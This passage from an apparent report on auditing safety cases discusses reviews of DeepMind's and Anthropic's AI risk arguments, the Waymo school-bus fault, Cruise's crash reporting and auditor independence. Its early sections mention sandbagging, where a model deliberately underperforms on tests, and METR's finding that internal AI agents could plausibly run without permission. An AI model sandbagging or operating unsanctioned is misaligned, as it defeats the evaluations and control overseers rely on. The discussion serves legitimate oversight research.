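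The reviewers also could not establish whether anybody had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind cited the case in the model card, the document that describes the model and its tests, but elsewhere called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is stricter than the standard for research. If DeepMind meant it only as research, some of their criticism is too harsh.

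DeepMind based the first premise on a further claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

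CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. However, the reviewers noticed that DeepMind's diagram contained a broader claim than its text, which mostly discusses severe harm "via scheming". The accidents refute the claim about people under ordinary oversight, but they are weaker evidence against a claim limited to deliberate, hidden action.

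The reviewers also read the sources DeepMind cited. DeepMind named two works as evidence of expert consensus that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers concluded that these works support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. For the claim about people under oversight, DeepMind listed its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

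The reviewers judged the tests behind the second premise somewhat more favorably. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. They considered expressing this support as a ratio of probabilities, as in the example of the tractor's rain trials, but decided the numbers would be too subjective. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, would make the second premise look true when it was false.

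In their counter-cases, the reviewers argued that the tests could not justify so strong a claim and that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing it in enough detail. They also argued that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it. A reviewer in aviation or the car industry would expect both kinds of evidence.

### What published documents allowed them to conclude

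The reviewers praised much of DeepMind's safety case. Its claim about inability avoids the harder task of proving that a model has good aims. They called the tests thoughtful, commended DeepMind for publishing them, and found the case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses. They attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. In the main text of their paper, they thank DeepMind but report no reply to the criticisms.

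Further access would not change some of the findings, such as a counterexample to a published claim or a citation that does not support the sentence it is attached to. Other findings mean only that DeepMind did not publish something. DeepMind may have a detailed model of the system, a hazard log and a definition of internal deployment, and the reviewers were careful to say only that they had not seen them.

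The lack of contact also slowed the review. The reviewers spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material that DeepMind could perhaps have provided in an afternoon. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. DeepMind meant the safety case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months. The review appeared almost a year after the safety case, too late to affect any decision about those models.

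Many of their recommendations tell reviewers to request the purpose of the case, precise definitions, models of the system and its surroundings, the developer's hazard analysis, and the conditions under which the case expires. They advise reviewers to analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that it does not limit what they look for. Reviewers should also ask which parts of the case the developer considers weakest. The reviewers want developers who must keep evidence secret to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders under controlled conditions.

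### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, has worked under conditions closer to those. Since 2025 it has reviewed several risk reports in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues, much as in a safety case, that the danger from its models is low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, and made staff available for interviews.

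A reviewer who has both the redacted and unredacted versions of a safety case can check whether the redactions change the impression a reader gets. In March 2026, METR (2026) used an unredacted version to review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

Two months later METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February report on automated research, the use of AI to develop better AI. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still have been true. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. People are also poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work, as METR had found in earlier research.

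METR had seen some of the non-public evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. Readers therefore need to check the scope of each review, even when the reviewer and developer are the same.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, shows most clearly what a confidential version can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and confidential versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the confidential indicators.

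The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

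METR had a different combination of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, so METR could combine its test results with facts about the models' working environment, which the DeepMind reviewers had lacked. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started running on a small scale without permission, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down.

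METR openly described weaknesses in the terms. A company could leave the project at any point without the public learning that it had taken part. The companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. But they could not veto the final report, which METR regarded as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

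### The redacted assessment of November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six person-months, with about fifteen interviews. The DeepMind review took four person-months, so the two reviews differed much more in access than in labour.

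METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's analyses of its speed. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is a combined benchmark score, which METR found was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

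Internal data mattered for this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could date progress from then rather than from the model's public launch.

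The interviews were less reliable. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it. A reviewer who had only the interviews might have reported a much larger effect than the data support.

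METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is close to what the DeepMind reviewers recommend for secret evidence.

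Such a table helps, but it cannot replace the evidence. For example, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement, as well as its honesty, on questions about which informed people disagree. METR's own team was not unanimous about the main estimate.

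Anyone can repeat the DeepMind review because it relied on public documents, but its reviewers could not find out what happened inside the company. METR could find out a good deal, but almost nobody can check how it interpreted what it found.

### Why developers limit access, and the proposed answers

Anthropic most often gives trade secrets as its reason for redacting material. It told METR that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason if one thinks AI is advancing too fast. In a study of acceleration, the best evidence of why a company's research is speeding up often describes what competitors would have to do to catch up, so the most informative passages are also the most likely to be redacted.

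Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on 27 November 2026. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

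Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter of the same title, that an argument against publication is not an argument against confidential disclosure. He asked for the report in confidence by 11 December. His logic seems right. Anthropic might argue that a parliamentary committee is less able to keep secrets than a specialist evaluator, but White's letter does not include that argument.

Giving reviewers access also creates security risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors. Each outsider who holds such information is another target for thieves. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

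Evaluators can reduce this risk by limiting what their own staff know. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could give auditors a summary of material too sensitive to share with them. The auditors would then need some assurance that the summary was faithful, particularly if the developer had built the system.

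Legal exposure is harder to document because companies seldom discuss it in public. A developer may fear that an auditor's criticism will become evidence in a lawsuit, and an auditor may fear being sued for testing a product in ways its terms of use forbid. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing that follows established good practice. They add that someone must still be liable when a model harms people.

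*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, which better-protected access alone would not achieve. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anybody to verify cleanly, and that the field has no settled way to measure the risk. Published evidence would let companies learn from one another, allow outside scientists to form their own views, and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

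Brundage and colleagues put more weight on the auditor's verdict. They point out that some details should stay secret and that many need an expert to interpret them, and they compare the auditor's role with that of a financial auditor, who sees the accounts and publishes an opinion. But financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules, so a reader knows roughly what a clean opinion means. AI has no comparable rules yet, so two competent auditors could see the same files and reach different verdicts. This makes Cotra's case for publishing the evidence considerably stronger.

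### Assurance levels for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the organisation.

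- AAL-1 corresponded to the best practice in AI when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

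In the file-deleting agent example, an AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that nobody had edited the logs and that the agent supplied for testing was the one staff used. Reviewers cannot do this by reading more documents if the company chooses which ones they see. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for research into verification methods and for early trials with the leading companies.

Existing reviews fit the scale only roughly. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as requiring deep and secure access to non-public information, and the DeepMind review falls outside that definition. METR's November assessment had much of the access they describe for AAL-2, but it covered one question, not the company's risks as a whole.

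The proposal separates the auditors' access from the public's. Company boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while everyone else might receive a summary or a redacted version. The public could see from an assurance level printed on that version how thoroughly the auditors had looked, but could not check how they had interpreted the redacted evidence.

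## Findings and corrective actions

Reviewers give the developer a list of findings, however much access they had. These findings improve safety only once the developer acts on them, and when a finding concerns a learned behaviour, it can be hard to tell whether the corrective action worked.

### Grades of finding

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. *Major nonconformity*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), gives the ISO/IEC 17021-1 definition, under which a nonconformity is major if it "affects the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results" and minor otherwise. A note to the definition suggests grading a nonconformity as major if there is significant doubt that the organisation controls its processes or that its products will meet requirements. Several minor nonconformities on the same issue can also add up to a major one if they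 reveal a systemic failure.

An observation, which some certifiers call an opportunity for improvement, records a weakness that breaks no requirement. Clients can usually ignore observations, so they have reason to prefer them to nonconformities. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, quotes a rule that forbids auditors from recording a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement.

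An audit of the driverless yard tractor might produce one finding of each kind.

| Grade | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Identify the conditions in which the system's abilities fall short (ISO 21448) | Engineers worked to "a standing adult", and the tractor detected a crouching driver at only 8.5 metres in light rain |
| Minor | Record the rainfall in every trial (the manufacturer's own procedure) | One of the 40 trial records has no rain-gauge reading |
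| Observation | None | The depot's logbook has no heading for near misses, so supervisors enter them under "other" |

The missing reading hardly matters. If the manufacturer discards that trial, 39 clean trials remain, and the highest failure rate consistent with them at 95 per cent confidence rises from 7.2 to 7.4 per cent. The gap would look the same on a checklist if the missing document were the only record of the tractor's stopping distance on wet concrete, but then there would be no evidence for the claim that the tractor stops in time.

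The false assumption is hard to grade for a different reason. It invalidates the claim that the tractor stops before it reaches a person, but an auditor looking for systemic failure could easily call it minor because it is one phrase in one document, written by a company whose processes may otherwise work well. The grades come from management system audits, where a pattern of slips usually matters more than any single slip, but one error can be enough to make a safety case fail.

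An auditor can test how serious a finding is by assuming that the doubtful item is false or missing, marking every claim that depends on it as unsupported, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, and checking how far up the argument the unsupported claims go. The missing rain reading leaves the claims above it supported, but the standing adult leaves the top claim unsupported. Only someone who understands the argument can apply this test, so a process auditor may need an engineer's help to grade a finding.

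Some auditors would prefer a simpler rule. A contributor to a discussion published by European Accreditation argued that certain unmet requirements should count as major even if nobody can demonstrate an effect on the management system. Auditors would probably apply this rule more consistently, but if it covered every requirement, the rain reading and the crouching driver would get the same grade.

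### From finding to closure

The auditor first writes down the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them. A statement such as "Detection of people is inadequate" is too vague for the manufacturer to act on. A better one gives the software release, the date, the rainfall, the distance (8.5 metres) and the clause that the manufacturer did not meet.

The manufacturer's next job is containment, which means protecting people before anyone knows the cause. It could keep pedestrians out of the yard in wet weather, or halve the tractor's speed to 9 km/h. At that speed the tractor travels 1.25 metres before the brakes act and another 1.25 metres while braking, so it stops in 2.5 metres instead of 7.5. Containment costs money every day it lasts, so the manufacturer has a reason to lift it early.

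The search for a root cause continues until it reaches something the organisation can change. The tractor detected the crouching driver late because its training and tests concentrated on standing people. They did so because the requirement specified a standing adult. Suppose an engineer had copied that wording from an older test for cars, and no step in the manufacturer's process compared the wording of requirements with that of claims. If the search stopped at "the network had too few images of crouching people", the process would still lack that comparison, and the next requirement could have the same kind of mismatch.

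Rewriting this requirement is a correction because it fixes only one instance. The corrective action is to add the missing comparison to the process and apply it to every existing claim about people. The comparison might reveal that a requirement about "a moving vehicle" supports a claim that also covers parked vehicles.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier must verify the correction and corrective action for a major nonconformity before it grants a certificate. For a minor one, it can accept the client's plan and check the result later. An auditor could verify the new comparison step by choosing requirements written after the change and looking for mismatches. A signed procedure and a training record prove only that the manufacturer introduced the step. The auditor should close the finding when there is evidence that the step works. Gathering that evidence can take months if engineers seldom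 write new requirements.

### Conditions, suspension and withdrawal

A certificate granted with minor nonconformities open is conditional in practice, because the client has to carry out the corrective action plan the certifier accepted. An assessor of a safety case can set a more direct condition, for example that a tractor may operate only in dry weather until evidence supports the claim that it is safe in rain.

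ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to suspend a certificate if the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or if the client refuses the necessary audits or asks for suspension. The certificate is invalid during suspension, which normally lasts no more than six months. If the client has not resolved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope. For example, a manufacturer whose scope is reduced might keep its certificate for electric forklifts but lose it for driverless tractors.

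When a certifier suspends a certificate, it tells the client, and it must state whether the certificate is valid if anybody asks. The standard doesn't require it to notify the depots that bought tractors because of the certificate, or the lorry drivers who walk among the tractors. A depot manager who never checks could rely on a suspended certificate for months. Suspension also doesn't stop the tractors from operating unless a law or contract makes the certificate a condition of use.

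### What would prove that a learned behaviour has changed

Engineers can respond to the incident with the crouching driver in at least three ways. They can fix this one case by making the tractor slow down at the corner where it happened, which protects people there. They can add the recording to the training data and retrain the network, which may teach it to recognise crouching people in general or only dark jackets beside that kind of trailer. Or they can remove the cause by changing how the company chooses the people and postures its data must cover.

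Replaying the original recording would mostly test whether the retrained network has memorised it, so the team needs new scenes that it kept out of training. Three postures, two light levels, three amounts of rain and two kinds of clothing give 36 combinations. At 95 per cent confidence, it takes 59 trials without a failure to support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent, so testing every combination to that standard would take 2,124 trials. Simulation is a good way to run them, provided that the engineers have checked the simulated rain and crouching figures against real ones.

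The old release, 4.2, should go through the same trials. If it also passes nearly all of them, the trials are too easy to show that retraining corrected anything. The engineers must also repeat the tests that the old release passed, because retraining adjusts numbers throughout the network. A tractor that now detects crouching people might also brake for every tyre on the ground, and staff might get annoyed and switch the detector off.

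The remaining evidence comes from the tractor's use in service. The manufacturer needs to count how often the tractor encounters a crouching person as well as how often it detects one late, because a month without late detections shows little if the tractor encountered nobody crouching.

### Waymo and the school buses

These questions arose in practice with a fault in Waymo's cars. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely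 that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

A regulatory process followed, rather than an audit. Nobody had agreed a scope with Waymo, and there was no certificate to suspend. NHTSA could legally require Waymo to provide information, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect, even if that remedy is a software update sent to the cars.

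Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, gives the company's account of the cause. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as obstructing the bus and drove on. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo reported no collisions.

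Waymo repaired more than one instance of the fault, because it changed the priority that had set the cars moving. But it did not give a full root cause in the filing, which left unexplained why its checks had let a change to prediction alter behaviour around school buses. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Peña (2026) said that Waymo issues no software update without review by three layers of management. If the same process was in place in August 2025, the release that introduced the fault passed that review.

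Austin ISD, a school district in Texas, has cameras on its buses and had been counting violations by Waymo cars. Its lawyers' letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The installation took until 17 November, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software. However, Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) reported that at least three violations in Austin came after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district's total was 24 by mid-January.

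| Who counted | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 citations it linked to the fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin ISD | 19 violations | Start of the school year to 20 November 2025 |
| Austin ISD | 24 violations | Start of the school year to mid-January 2026 |
| Atlanta's public schools | 6 violations | Reported by December 2025 |

Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a Waymo statement claiming "material improvement" since the update. The Austin counts are not enough to confirm this, because the drop could be due to chance. The district recorded five more violations in about eight weeks, probably including three weeks of holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, five school weeks would produce seven or eight violations on average, and five or fewer about one time in four.

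A better test needs the number of school buses the cars met. In February 2026, Peña told senators that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters every week, according to CBS News. At 2,000 a week, ten weeks without a violation would support a violation rate below about one in 6,700 encounters. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo for the number of encounters, the software version in each incident, the causes, every relevant design change and the results of Waymo's tests. An auditor checking any software correction could ask for most of the same information.

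Waymo also tested its cars with real buses. According to a trade-press account filed with the Oregon Legislature, an official supplied seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars, after which there were "another two or three violations". A parking lot is a good place to study lights and stop arms, but it is less suited to reproducing encounters with a bus in moving traffic, where a car may classify itself as blocking the way.

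A violation on 12 January 2026 had a cause that Waymo's recall filing does not mention. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

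Two months earlier, Waymo had announced that its remote assistance programme passed TÜV SÜD's audit. One wrong answer from a remote assistant does not invalidate the audit, but retraining the car would not prevent another wrong answer. Waymo would need to know what the assistant could see, how the question was worded on the screen, and why the car accepted an answer that its own cameras might have contradicted.

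Koopman, the engineer behind much of UL 4600, doubts that the stated cause was complete. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that neither stopped nor visibly slowed, whereas Waymo described cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off. If he has read the videos correctly, the November fix addressed only part of the problem.

He also compares Waymo's 24 violations among about 200 cars in Austin with the roughly 1 per cent of human drivers who were caught. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car and so meets more buses. His point about repetition is stronger. A district police official said about 98 per cent of drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault that remains after one citation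 can appear in any of them.

The sharpest disagreement was over containment. Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days, which included the busiest hours, until it had a proven fix. Waymo declined, according to the district's police chief. Waymo argued that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers, but that average over all driving is not enough to establish whether the cars are safe around school buses. Koopman proposed treating stopped school buses as outside the operational design domain, by avoiding bus routes or stops at the scheduled times.

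Waymo responded to other faults in 2026 by restricting its cars' operation. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy for cars that drove into standing water, and it restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones.

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

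Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. At the old rate, Austin alone would have had around 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks since then, so if the statement is accurate, something probably changed. It may have been the software, the remote assistants or the routes, and the number of citations isn't enough to tell which.

Together, the two statements also suggest that the November fix had a limited effect. If citations are a fair guide to incidents, most of the later incidents happened in the roughly four months between mid-November and March. The faulty release had been in wide use for only two months before the fix, so the weekly rate can have dropped by about half at most, although a growing fleet might partly explain why it did not drop further. Later changes would then account for most of the improvement.

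Waymo could confirm within days that every car had the new software, but a year later it was still unclear whether the cars had stopped passing school buses.

### Cruise after the October 2023 crash

Cruise, the driverless-car company owned mainly by General Motors, had to correct its reporting as well as its software. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took the driverless cars off the state's roads, which suspending a voluntary certificate would not have done.

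Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to review the crash. It published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the robotaxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. The software therefore made the car pull over, which is a reasonable response to many side impacts.

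Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to let a video of the crash "speak for itself", but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to deceive.

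In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine. Quinn Emanuel's earlier account of what employees knew and did was detailed and damaging, but it was more lenient about intent than Cruise's admission.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 for a software update meant to keep a car stationary after a crash like this one. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate was lower, Cruise would have to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision. The evidence for the update therefore had to come from staged collisions, simulation and an argument about the cause.

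NHTSA dealt with the reporting failure in a consent order, a binding settlement, on 30 September 2024. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and submit a corrective action plan for its crash reports. For at least two years, Cruise would also have to meet NHTSA regularly and give the agency more information about its fleet, mileage and software changes. Reporting is easier to verify than a learned behaviour, because a regulator can compare each report with the video and the vehicle's logs. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides for the public.

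## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

Cruise chose and paid the lawyers who reviewed its conduct, and their report was more lenient about intent than the company's later admission to prosecutors. The fee may not explain the difference, since prosecutors have powers that a law firm lacks. But a reader of the report could not tell whether the fee had influenced it, and most audits raise the same doubt because the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor.

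### Independent of whom?

An auditor can be independent of the design team, the company, the company's money, and any advice the auditor gave the company earlier. The yard tractor's requirement about "a standing adult" shows why each matters. The engineer who wrote the phrase will probably overlook the problem again. A colleague in another department may notice it, but works for the same chief executive, who has promised delivery in June. An outside firm doesn't report to that executive, but it may want another contract next year. If the firm suggested the wording, it would also have to report its own mistake.

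| Examiner of the tractor's safety case | Independent of the design team | Of the company | Of its money | Of earlier advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer from another department | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| Consultancy that helped write the hazard log | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Certifier hired by the manufacturer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inspector sent and paid by a regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

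UL 4600 accepts an internal examiner, but Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too weak to give outsiders credible assurance about frontier AI.

Owning shares in the audited company or depending on one large client can also influence an auditor. Many AI experts own shares in a frontier company, and former employees of private companies cannot easily sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also note that relying on one client for 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees raises concern in other fields. An auditor with clients of equal size needs at least ten to stay within the 10 per cent limit, or seven for 15 per cent, which is difficult for a firm that works only for frontier AI developers.

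### The grades in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508

ISO 26262 grades the independence of the people who carry out its confirmation measures from I0 to I3.

| Grade | Who may examine the work |
|---|---|
| I0 | Examination is advisable but optional; the examiner must not be the author |
| I1 | Examination is compulsory; the examiner must not be the author |
| I2 | Compulsory; the examiner comes from outside the team and has a different direct superior |
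| I3 | Compulsory; the examiner comes from outside the department, with separate management, resources and authority over release |

The required grade of independence rises with the ASIL, the standard's measure of risk. For the functional safety audit and assessment, ASIL A has no requirement, B requires I0, C requires I2 and D requires I3. The review of the hazard analysis requires I3 at every ASIL. This exception is sensible because engineers derive the ASIL from that analysis, so a mistake there could lower both the ASIL and the independence required for most later checks.

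IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronic systems, including those in factories and chemical plants. It sets minimum levels of independence for the people who assess functional safety. For early work, such as hazard analysis, the required level depends on how many people a failure could hurt. For the design of the safety system, it depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 of how dependably a safety function must work.

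| Worst consequence | SIL | Minimum independence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Another person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Another person or another department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Another department or another organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Another organisation |

In the two middle rows, the stricter option applies if the design is new or complex, or if the developer has little experience with similar ones. A driverless tractor that could kill one person would fall in the second row, and because the design is new, the assessor would have to come from another department. Intertek (2026), a testing company, offers to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above.

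Even I3 allows the examiner to be an employee of the developer, and IEC's "another organisation" can be a firm that the developer selects and pays. The grades separate the examiner from the developer's managers but do little about who pays the examiner.

Advising a client before auditing it can also weaken an auditor's independence, though less obviously. Intertek, for example, also sells reviews during a project, in which it points out gaps before they become risks. These reviews are useful, but a firm that has approved a client's safety plan has a reason not to find fault with it later.

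### The argument for third-party audit

The usual argument for sending in an outsider has four premises:

1. The developer is biased towards concluding that its system is safe.
2. The auditor is not biased.
3. The auditor can detect serious faults.
4. Adverse findings have consequences.

Therefore, a favourable report from the auditor is evidence that the system is safe.

The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the second and third premises. Suppose an auditor of an unsafe tractor finds the serious fault with probability d and, having found it, reports it with probability h. If a safe tractor always gets a favourable report, such a report is 1 / (1 − d × h) times as likely for a safe tractor as for an unsafe one.

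| Chance of finding the fault (d) | Chance of reporting it (h) | Ratio | Reader's confidence, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 80% | 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 40% | 100% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 40% | 50% | 1.3 | 56% |

An auditor who finds 40 per cent of serious faults and reports them all is as useful as one who finds 80 per cent and hides half, because both report the same number. Independence affects only the share of discovered faults that an auditor reports.

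The first premise survives the objection that the developer has more to lose from an accident than anybody else in the business. Cruise, for example, never resumed driverless rides for the public after its crash. The risk of such a loss gives a company a strong motive to be careful, but only if its staff think an accident is likely. Sincere people can be biased about that, as the team behind the Nimrod's safety case was when it believed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

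Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the company under audit typically chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report. An auditor who refuses fees may still need the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators of frontier AI may soften their findings to keep access to future models.

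Some argue that auditors will stay honest to protect their reputations. That works when the readers of audits eventually learn which auditors were wrong, but for an accident expected once in 100 million miles, this may take years. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that more accurate auditors can charge more, but they add that even markets with a few large, well-known auditors have failed without regulatory oversight.

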